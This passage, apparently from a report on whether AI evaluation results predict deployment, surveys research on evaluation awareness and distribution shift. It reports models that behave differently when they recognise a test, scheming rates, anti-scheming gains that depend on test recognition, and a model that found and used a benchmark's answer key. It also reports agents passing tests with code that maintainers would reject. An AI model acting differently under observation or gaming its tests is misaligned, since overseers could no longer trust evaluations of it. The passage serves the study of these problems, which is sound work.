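A simulation in the same paper shows that a system can behave differently in testing and deployment without any intention to deceive. An agent crosses a grid with deadly lava squares. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava, but in deployment they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

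Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model to give one harmless label when an opening message announced an evaluation and another when it announced normal use. The model made no errors on new prompts, but when the opening messages were reworded, it gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. So standard training can be used to make a model behave differently in tests, though here the behaviour depended heavily on the exact wording of the cue.

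The paper also contains a more encouraging result. Let $I(Z;R)$ be the mutual information, in nats, between the signal and the setting $R$, which is equally likely to be testing or deployment. If the setting affects behaviour only through $Z$, the total variation distance $V$ between behaviour in the two settings satisfies

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}.$$

Suppose the system's only cue appears in 60% of tests and 40% of real jobs. The mutual information is then about 0.02 nats, so the frequency of any behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between the two settings. An evaluator can therefore limit the gap by making tests hard to tell from real use. But $Z$ has to include every cue the system can detect, even those no evaluator has noticed.

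### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this gap. Take some property of behaviour, such as how often the agent asks before deleting. Let $P_T$ be its average in test-like contexts and $P_D$ its average in deployment-like contexts, for the same tasks and with the same scoring rule. The Evaluation Differential is

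$$\text{ED} = P_T - P_D.$$

A score averaged over test-like and deployment-like contexts does not identify the differential between them. Suppose half of all runs are test-like and half are deployment-like. One policy scores 1 in every test-like run and 0 in every deployment-like run. Another scores 1/2 in every run. Both average 1/2, but the differential is 1 for the first policy and 0 for the second.

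An evaluator who has this mixture of runs can solve the problem by reporting the two halves separately. The coding agent's evaluator has only test-like runs, so she cannot do this. For her, the relevant rival is a policy that scores 1 everywhere. It gets the same test score as the policy that scores 1 only in tests, so the differentials are again 0 in tests and 1 in use.

An estimate of the differential helps show which safety claims still hold. In an example from the paper, a system schemes, or covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, in 5% of test runs. A developer claims the rate in deployment is at most 10%. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 points, the deployment rate is 25% and the claim is false. The weaker claim that the system can scheme still holds, because it schemed in some test runs. Some tasks exist only as tests, and for these Vishwarupe and colleagues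 classify the claim as undetermined.

### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 language models records of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones, and asked which were tests. It reports AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest.

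An AUROC of 0.89 implies that at some cut-off, the model flags test records more often than real ones by at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-0.89)} = 0.53$, or 53 percentage points. If a system acted on this judgement, the rate of a given behaviour could differ by the same amount between testing and use. Part of the score may reflect subject matter, since most of the test records were short questions and answers, while the real ones included more coding sessions.

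These results show whether models can recognise a test when asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that they do not reveal whether a model recognised the test while answering the original prompt. Li and colleagues treat prompted recognition as an upper bound on spontaneous recognition. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not test.

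Researchers can also look for spontaneous recognition in a model's written reasoning or in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did both for six models with publicly available weights. The table compares some of their results with figures from developers and outside evaluators, as reported by Li et al. and Vishwarupe et al.

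| Model and setting | Where researchers looked | Share with signs of recognition | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scheming tests | written reasoning | up to a third | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one alignment evaluation | written output | about 9% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Six open-weight models, honesty test | written output | 0.2% to 6.1% | Heidari and colleagues |
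| Anthropic study, coding benchmark | activations | about 26% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Anthropic study, destructive-coding test | activations | 16% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
| Anthropic study, real conversations | activations | under 1% | Vishwarupe and colleagues |

The rates can also change during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that *verbalised* recognition, which a model states in its reasoning or output, rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. This could mean that the model recognised more tests, or that it more often said so when it recognised one.

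Other studies find much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that frontier models very rarely mentioned being tested, but treats this rate as a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's Mythos model behaved differently when tested, with no sign of this in its written reasoning.

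The rate also depends on the scoring instructions, so a single percentage means little without them. Heidari and colleagues first had a language model score outputs from 0 to 3 and choose the lower score when in doubt. About 3% to 6% of outputs from the fine-tuned Olmo models scored above zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, between 57% and 67% of their outputs scored above zero.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

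The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change whether a model reasons about being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for scheming, on training models not to scheme. The training reduced covert actions but also made the models more aware of their situation. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they inserted it. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the models recognising that they might be in a test, and might not carry over to real use.

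Results for open-weight models are mixed. Bharadwaj summarises research by Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that newer models mention tests more often, which inflates their measured safety. Heidari and colleagues add that saying it recognised a test made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more often on a safety benchmark. But they cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that inserting or removing such remarks had little effect on open-weight reasoning models.

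These findings are compatible if recognizing a test affects a model's behavior more than remarking on it does. Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), cited by Heidari and colleagues, trained models on documents describing how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer without ever mentioning a test. Deleting a remark about testing from a model's reasoning may therefore leave whatever produced it in place.

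A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, note that it may try harder to pass, or it may comply more readily with a harmful request because nothing real seems to be at stake. In the second case, a safety test makes the model look less safe than it is in use, so evaluators can't assume that deployment is more dangerous than testing.

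Recognizing a test can affect capability scores too. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that a web-research question came from the BrowseComp benchmark, then found and used the answer key. Anthropic later improved its checks for unintended solutions and lowered the model's best multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%. The correction is small because only 11 further answers were suspect, and 8 of those were still correct when the model retried the questions without the leaked material.

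### How developers report it

A system card is a document in which a developer reports its tests of a model. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both list evaluation awareness among the subjects of their alignment assessments. Heidari and colleagues cite documents from Google and OpenAI that also report evaluation awareness.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic went beyond counting remarks about being tested and inhibited the activations associated with recognising a test. According to the results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, particularly misuse and cooperation with harmful instructions from an operator, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more likely to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request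 is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

The two readings predict different behaviour in deployment, and the experiment does not distinguish between them. Mowshowitz suggests that the second should not be difficult to test. The experiment is still more informative than a count of remarks, because it measures how much a particular behaviour depends on the signal.

In his later *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's outputs mentioned being tested more often than those of Opus 4.7 or Mythos, although one automated auditing tool showed the opposite. Anthropic still kept its overall assessment of alignment risk at "very low". According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because its outputs mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

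### Tests that resemble real use

Systems sometimes misclassify tests as real use, and evaluators can make use of these errors. Suppose the coding agent classifies 20% of tests as real jobs. It deletes files without asking in 25% of the jobs it classifies as real, and never in other jobs. It therefore deletes files without asking in 5% of tests. An evaluator who knew the 20% figure could divide 5% by 20% to recover the 25% rate for jobs the agent classifies as real.

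If the agent instead passed 1,000 such tests without an error, she could be 95% confident that this rate was below about 1.5%. But the calculation is valid only if the tests the agent fails to recognise are otherwise typical. If those tests are all trivial jobs, and the agent recognises every test in which it could delete something valuable, the 1,000 passes provide no evidence about how it treats valuable files in use.

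Evaluators can make tests more realistic by reusing real conversations. Li and colleagues describe a method from OpenAI researchers in which evaluators remove the last response from a real conversation and have the new model write it. The user's messages are genuine, but the earlier responses may come from another model, and Li and colleagues found that this leaves a detectable trace. The model that wrote the original responses accounted for 8.4% to 11.3% of the variation in how test-like the records seemed. Replacing more messages, up to nine, did not steadily reduce this share.

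This means that reusing real prompts is not enough to make $I(Z;R)$ zero, though it doesn't show that models use the trace to decide how to behave. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario looked, so adding background detail to an implausible task may do little to prevent recognition. A company could also start with a few real jobs under close supervision, which would give it observations from the target environment.

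### Evidence from inside the model

Santos-Grueiro proposes adding a model's internal states to the evidence. The observation model then gives the probability of a response together with the activations that led to it. A steady agent and a test-dependent one might give the same response but have different activations, and they would then no longer be source-indistinguishable.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* showed that such probes can separate test prompts from real ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Heidari and colleagues found the same in all six of their models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at each model's best layer. But a steady agent can also recognise tests and still behave well, so evidence that a model recognises tests does not show that the model is test-dependent.

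Interventions are more informative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations, which made it behave in a test as it did with real users. They could confirm the match because they had created the difference themselves. An evaluator with an unfamiliar model has to assume that suppressing its recognition of a test reproduces its behaviour in deployment.

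There are reasons to doubt that assumption. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes mostly respond to the standard format of benchmark questions and fail to generalise across free-form prompts. Suppressing what such a probe detects might hide the format from the model but leave other cues. Heidari and colleagues found that a prompt's probe score poorly predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models it was no better than for a random direction in the activations. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's interventions on Opus 4.6 reduced verbalised recognition of tests more than unverbalised recognition.

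### How likely is a test-dependent system?

Santos-Grueiro's theorem shows that a test-dependent system can produce good test results. It gives no reason to think that a particular model is test-dependent, and Santos-Grueiro explicitly denies that compliant behaviour implies deception. The small model in the demonstration was test-dependent because its training rewarded that behaviour. For a model with ordinary training, the evaluator needs some other reason to take the possibility of test-dependence seriously.

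Measurements show that many frontier models can recognise tests, and that in some of them recognition changes some safety-related behaviour. A moderate difference between behaviour in tests and in use is therefore a realistic possibility for similar models. There is much less support for the extreme case, a model that behaves well in every test and badly whenever it is unobserved. In Opus 4.6, suppressing recognition had modest effects, concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, although the intervention may have missed part of recognition's effect.

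The company can compare such evidence with the differential between testing and use that would change its decision. Its coding agent handles 95% of test jobs properly and the present tool handles 85% of real ones, so the agent is the better choice if its differential is below 10 points. If suppressing the agent's recognition of tests lowers its score by 2 points, the company should keep the present tool only if it thinks the intervention captured less than a fifth of the true differential.

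## How well test scores have predicted performance elsewhere

The two-hypothesis theorem shows that test scores can fail to predict performance elsewhere, but not how often they do. Measuring that requires testing the same systems in both the source and target environments. A drop from source to target shows that the score did not hold in the target, but the drop may still have been predictable. To show that it wasn't, someone would have to find two admissible hypotheses that fit all the evidence available beforehand and disagree about the target.

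### New photographs for old benchmarks

ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They drew photographs from the same sources and gave the people who checked the labels the same instructions. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. These are some of the ImageNet results:

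| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models' ranking barely changed. The model with the highest original score was less than 0.1 points below the best model on the new photographs, although its accuracy there was 10.7 points lower than its original score.

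Sampling error can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 new ImageNet photographs it is only about one point either way. The results also count against a more popular explanation, that researchers had tuned their models to the original test images for years. If that were the cause, the newest models, which had benefited most from tuning, should have gained least on the new images, but each extra point on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test. Recht and colleagues think their photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest ones from their pool of candidates, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

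Nobody could have calculated this drop from the original test alone. But the difference in difficulty was in the photographs themselves, so an evaluator could have looked for it before running any model on them.

### A line through thousands of models

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with more than 3,000 models and many more kinds of shift. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy in the target against its accuracy in the source, and for most shifts the points lay close to a straight line. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for.

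| Task | What differs in the target | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 objects | newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet objects | newly collected photographs | 219 | 0.996 |
| Land use in satellite images | later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Position of household objects | lighting and texture | 39 | 0.975 |
| Animals, pretrained models | different camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
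| Animals, models trained from scratch | different camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The earlier bound based on total variation distance would have allowed a wide range of target scores in most of these cases, but the models' scores fell within a narrow part of it. The household-object task is relevant to robots, which must locate objects before picking them up. However, all its images were rendered, so the result shows that scores carry over between simulations but doesn't show that they carry over to a real kitchen.

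The lines are straight on a transformed scale, the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $a$ of the area to its left. An accuracy of 84% becomes about 1, and 97.7% becomes about 2. A line on this scale has the form

$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{target}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{source}}).$$

In Recht and colleagues' summary of seven CIFAR-10 models, the drop in accuracy ranges from 2.9 to 12.5 percentage points, but on the probit scale it is nearly constant, between 0.42 and 0.47.

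Someone could have used this regularity to predict the strongest model's accuracy on the new photographs. The weakest of the seven models fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, a drop of 0.447 on the probit scale. The strongest had an original accuracy of 98.4%, or 2.144 on that scale. Subtracting 0.447 gives 1.697, which corresponds to 95.5%, the accuracy it achieved on the new photographs. The calculation requires labelled images from the target, but only to test an old, weak model.

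### What the line assumes

To predict a new model's accuracy this way, the evaluator has to assume that the model lies on the same line as the earlier ones. This is a linking assumption about the models rather than the data. Source tests of the new model can't check this assumption, because they give only the model's horizontal position on the plot.

The assumption failed on the animal photographs, where models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on those photographs. An evaluator who had fitted a line to the models trained from scratch would therefore have predicted the first pretrained model's performance poorly. On the satellite images, however, both kinds of model followed the same line.

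If the assumption holds exactly and the line slopes upwards, the best model in the source is also the best in the target, so choosing by source score has no regret. But real models scatter around the line, which matters more when the candidates are close together. Suppose the scatter has a standard deviation of 1 point. For a wide range of models whose predicted target scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, $R^2 = 100/101$, or 0.99. For a shortlist whose predicted scores have a standard deviation of only half a point, $R^2 = 0.25/1.25$, or 0.20. A nearly perfect correlation across a decade of models may therefore help little in choosing among the best current ones.

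*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes a way to find the line without target labels. It uses the share of inputs on which two neural networks give the same answer, which can be measured without knowing the right answers. When accuracy follows a line, this agreement tends to follow one with nearly the same slope and position, so the evaluator can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. Doing so relies on an assumption about the shift, which can fail under concept shift.

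### When the correlation breaks or reverses

Miller and colleagues found exceptions even among simple changes to the same photographs. When they added fog to the CIFAR-10 images, models' accuracies on the original and altered images fell close to a line, with an $R^2$ of 0.990. When they added random noise to each pixel, the accuracies did not. Their theoretical model suggests that the result depends partly on how the shift changes the way parts of the input vary together.

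Source and target accuracy can also be negatively correlated. In the coloured-digit task of Arjovsky and colleagues, colour matches the label 85% of the time on average in the two training sets but 10% of the time in the target, while shape matches it 75% of the time everywhere. A rule that follows colour on a randomly chosen share $q$ of images and shape on the rest has an accuracy, in percentage points, of $75 + 10q$ in the source and $75 - 65q$ in the target. Rules with different values of $q$ therefore lie on a straight line, along which target accuracy falls by 6.5 points for each point gained in the source. An evaluator who picked the rule with the highest source score would have the largest possible regret, 65 points.

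In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with *nuisance features*, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative, even without a shortcut as obvious as colour. For example, a model may use such features to memorise training cases with wrong labels, then make errors when the features change. For linear classifiers, Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower limit on target error under stated conditions on the noise and the nuisance features.

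This makes the correlation harder to rely on for a new kind of shift. Noisy labels and irrelevant features are common, and an evaluator who has never measured a model in the target environment doesn't know whether the line slopes up, slopes down or doesn't exist there. But the result doesn't make a reversal likely in any particular case. Most of the natural shifts that Miller and colleagues studied produced an upward line, which is decent evidence for similar shifts in image classification.

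### Equal scores, different behaviour

Models that share a design, a training set and a test score can behave differently elsewhere. A number called the *seed* determines the random values from which training usually starts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, meaning test cases from the same distribution as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over another, so the developer gets an arbitrary one.

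D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a more familiar failure. They cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious ones. The marks helped predict the diagnosis, so a model had to use them to get the best held-out score, and retraining with a new seed would probably not help. When a procedure is underspecified, some models with the best score rely on suitable features and others don't.

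D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for variation between models. They train the same model repeatedly, changing only something arbitrary, such as the seed, and confirm that held-out performance stays the same. They then apply *stress tests*, which may compare subgroups, use data from a changed distribution, or edit an input to see whether the answer changes. Underspecification explains a drop in performance if the models diverge, but not if they all get worse by the same amount. The researchers found this divergence in every application they tried, including medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

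Miller and colleagues trained many neural networks and simpler models, with various seeds, to find tumours in images of breast tissue. The source and target images came from different hospitals, which stained and scanned their samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy in the source, target accuracy ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. If ten such models were spread evenly over this range, an evaluator who chose one at random would have an expected regret of 22.5 points, and she could not use the source scores to choose better.

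Miller and colleagues also averaged each kind of model over ten training runs, which should remove most of the effect of the seed. The averages still varied greatly, so the seed was not the main cause of this spread, and much of it must come from the models' designs. Training on artificially altered images reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

Neither study meets the theorem's first condition, because equal scores alone don't satisfy it. An evaluator could, for instance, give two of the tissue models the same source images with altered colours and see which one changes its answers. The studies establish only that a held-out score isn't enough to predict performance elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trace the problem to a lack of overlap in the training data, which often don't contain the cases that would separate a good rule from a shortcut. If nobody can create such cases in the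 source either, then no source test is enough.

### Working backwards from a drop

An evaluator who has labels from the target can estimate how much of a drop in performance each kind of shift explains. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. The paper's method compares the two states on a shared population of the kinds of people common in both.

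The following figures are invented, but they produce the same two averages.

| Group | Share in West Virginia | Share in Maryland | Accuracy in West Virginia | Accuracy in Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 80% | 75% |
| B | 40% | 40% | 55% | 55% |
| C | 0% | 30% | unknown | 55% |

If a group makes up a share $p$ of the source and $q$ of the target, Cai and colleagues weight it in proportion to $pq/(p+q)$. Here that gives A and B half the shared population each and leaves out C. The drop then has three steps:

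- Moving from West Virginia's mix to the shared one, with West Virginia's accuracies, lowers the average from 70% to 67.5%, because the model found group B harder.
- Switching to Maryland's accuracies lowers it to 65%, because the relation between the census data and employment differs for group A.
- Moving to Maryland's full mix lowers it to 61%, mostly because of people the model had never seen.

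Reweighting the training data may help with the first step, while the other two may require new data from Maryland. The sizes of the steps depend partly on how the analyst defines the shared population. If the weights are proportional to the smaller of $p$ and $q$, another option Cai and colleagues mention, the steps become 4.3, 2.1 and 2.6 points. They report that this choice didn't affect their practical conclusions much, and they warn against reading much into the division between the first and last steps.

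An evaluator could have calculated only the first step in advance, from West Virginia's labels and Maryland's unlabelled census data. If she had also assumed that the accuracies for groups A and B would carry over, she would have put overall accuracy in Maryland between 46% and 76%, since accuracy on group C could be anything. This range contains both the actual 61% and the 70% that would have meant no drop.

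An average also doesn't show which groups are affected. In the example, group A lost five points and group B lost none. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a method that first searches for subgroups with a large drop in performance, then looks for the variables responsible. An expert has to decide beforehand how large the subgroup and the drop must be to matter.

### Medical advice from language models

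The drop from 95% to 34% mentioned at the start comes from a randomized trial of 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. For each one, they named the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance.

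Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

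| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| A language model acting as the patient, with a model's help | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants with a model's help | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

Participants who used a model were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which means a success rate of about 47% if participants with models succeeded a third of the time. This comparison matters more than the drop from 95%, because someone deciding whether to offer such a model to the public needs to know how people would do without it, and the model's benchmark scores don't measure that.

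#### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only 7 of those. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

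GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. Participants often left these conditions out of their final answers. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones, since 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

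#### Whether existing tests predicted the result

Bean and colleagues compared the trial with two common kinds of test. The first used 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely uncorrelated with participants' results. In several cases, a model got over 80% of the questions about a condition right, while fewer than 20% of participants using that model gave the right answer in the matching scenario.

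The second test used another language model to play the patient. If simulated patients predicted real participants perfectly, scoring 10 points higher in one scenario than another would mean real participants did too, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing an action and close to zero for naming conditions. Simulated patients also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

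Both comparisons are mostly about differences between scenarios. The trial included only three models, too few to show whether a model that scores higher when tested alone tends to be better for users. Llama 3 scored highest alone and Command R+ lowest, but Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users. Its lead was within the margin of error.

The trial fits the theorem well in one respect. Exam questions involve no user, so a model would answer them the same way whether future users described their symptoms well or badly. More questions could not have settled how well people would do with the model. But an evaluator who knew of two earlier studies had good reason to expect a drop in performance, even if she couldn't have predicted its size. As Bean and colleagues point out, one study found that radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI system's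 help than without it, and worse than the system did alone. The other found nearly the same for doctors who used a language model to make diagnoses.

All three models date from 2024, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too.

#### Dividing up the 61 points

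*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* divides the drop in accuracy at naming medical conditions into three steps. The models' accuracy fell from 95% to 83% when patients instead of doctors wrote the query but sent only one message, and to 64% when they could have a conversation of several messages. The remaining fall, to 34%, came from what people did with the answers. The paper concludes that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap (31 of 61 points), because they can reproduce patients' queries and conversations but not their decisions.

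The size of each step depends on the order in which the steps are taken. Putting conversation first would require measuring how well a model does over several messages written by a doctor. If it scored 90%, conversation would account for 5 points and the switch to patients' own words for 26. The analysis notes this problem and treats its figures as a rough guide to which assumptions are worth testing.

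It adds that the steps for the wording and the conversation always sum to 31 points, whichever comes first. This is true only if both come before the step for people's decisions. In the published order, people's decisions lowered accuracy from 64% to 34%, which means people kept about 53% of the correct suggestions. If they had kept the same share of the suggestions from a model with complete information, their decisions would have lowered accuracy from 95% to about 50.5%. That drop of 44.5 points would leave only 16.5 for the wording and the conversation. The claim that better benchmarks could close half the gap is therefore less secure than the total of 61 points.

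The middle figure is also uncertain. The analysis gives accuracy after a full conversation as 64%, but the trial's rates for the three models average about 69%. Using 69%, the steps would be roughly 12, 14 and 35 points.

The analysis discusses two other studies, which found smaller or different failures. In one, language models that did well on licensing exams did up to 15% worse when diagnosing cases from real hospital records. In the other, health workers liked a model's advice and reconsidered their decisions because of it, but became no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. The source measure in that study was the workers' opinion of the advice, while the target measure was whether the advice worked.

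### Coding agents

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks* contrasts medicine with coding, where it considers evaluations representative of deployment because a test can run the code. There is evidence against this view. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from public software projects, scores an AI agent's proposed code change by running a set of tests on it. In practice, a project's maintainers read a proposed change and decide whether to accept it.

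METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares passing the benchmark's tests with meeting maintainers' standards for merging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

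Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to adjust for this, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. The adjusted rates were on average 24 points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. Even after allowing for their inconsistency, maintainers would not have accepted roughly half the changes that passed the tests.

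METR's error margins don't include the uncertainty in the adjustment. With 47 changes, the true approval rate for human work could plausibly be from 55% to 81%, which would put the model in the example between 42% and 62%. Even so, a gap remained in all three projects.

Some rejected changes failed to solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments affects comparisons between models as well as each model's absolute score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 51 of the 95 problems and Claude 4 Opus on 60, but the maintainers' approval rate hardly rose. In many cases, the newer model passed tests that the older one had failed, but with poor code. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as the best Anthropic models but wrote noticeably worse code by the maintainers' standards.

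METR also found that approval rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but this result is weak. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so the data don't show whether the gap is growing.

In this comparison, the problems and the proposed changes were the same in the source and the target, and only the standard of judgement differed. The evaluator could have found the gap without deploying anything by asking maintainers to review the benchmark's output, as METR did. The drop therefore shows that passing the tests is an incomplete measure of acceptable code, not that acceptance was impossible to predict. METR also notes that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might remove many of the style problems.

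Benchmarks can also underestimate what an agent would achieve. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests attached to a proposed change may be too strict, because they were written to check one particular solution. METR looked for this in 27 problems and found only one where the scorer had rejected a valid change, though with so few problems the true rate could be as high as 16%.

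*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what agents did during tests to identify scores that were too high or too low. Some agents found the answers in a project's later history. Others failed because a tool was missing or the scorer contained a bug, and one such bug lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a set of tasks by 16%. In a benchmark that simulates an airline's customer service, the researchers found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led to a large underestimate of how reliably the best agents could succeed five times in a row. The records also revealed failures that the scores did not reflect and that would probably be catastrophic in real use, so an agent could be better than its score suggests and still be unsuitable for the airline.

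These records come from the source environment, so an evaluator can read them without any access to the target.

### Safety prompts and ordinary conversations

The evidence on safety tests so far mostly concerns inputs rather than outcomes. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, found that prompts in the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench share few words with ordinary chat queries. Comparing them by meaning, using numerical representations from a language model, gave almost the same result. Average similarity was 0.19 among the benchmark prompts and 0.055 between them and the chat queries.

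This ratio of about 3.5 would be large even if the benchmarks were just narrower than ordinary conversation, since prompts on a few subjects resemble one another more than they resemble prompts in general. The paper therefore also measured the distance between whole distributions. By one such measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the chat queries. Good results on both are not evidence that the two benchmarks together cover the range of real use.

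The paper didn't test whether any model behaved worse on the chat queries. It also notes that the comparison covers only queries from ordinary users, while a deployed model also receives deliberate attacks, some disguised as role-play or written in code. Benchmarks built from attacks could differ greatly from ordinary conversation and still resemble real attacks. Measuring that resemblance would require a large public collection of real attacks, and the paper's authors know of none. They consider building one more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

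## Collecting evidence in the target environment

The two-hypothesis theorem applies only while all observations come from the source. In the earlier choice between systems A and B, A gets 90% of target cases right under the A-stable hypothesis and 60% under the B-stable hypothesis. Suppose the evaluator runs A on $n$ independent target cases whose right answers she knows, and accepts the A-stable hypothesis if A gets more than 75% of them right. She reaches the wrong conclusion only if A's score in the sample misses its true accuracy by 0.15 or more in a particular direction. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability of this is at most

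$$e^{-2n(0.15)^2} = e^{-0.045n},$$

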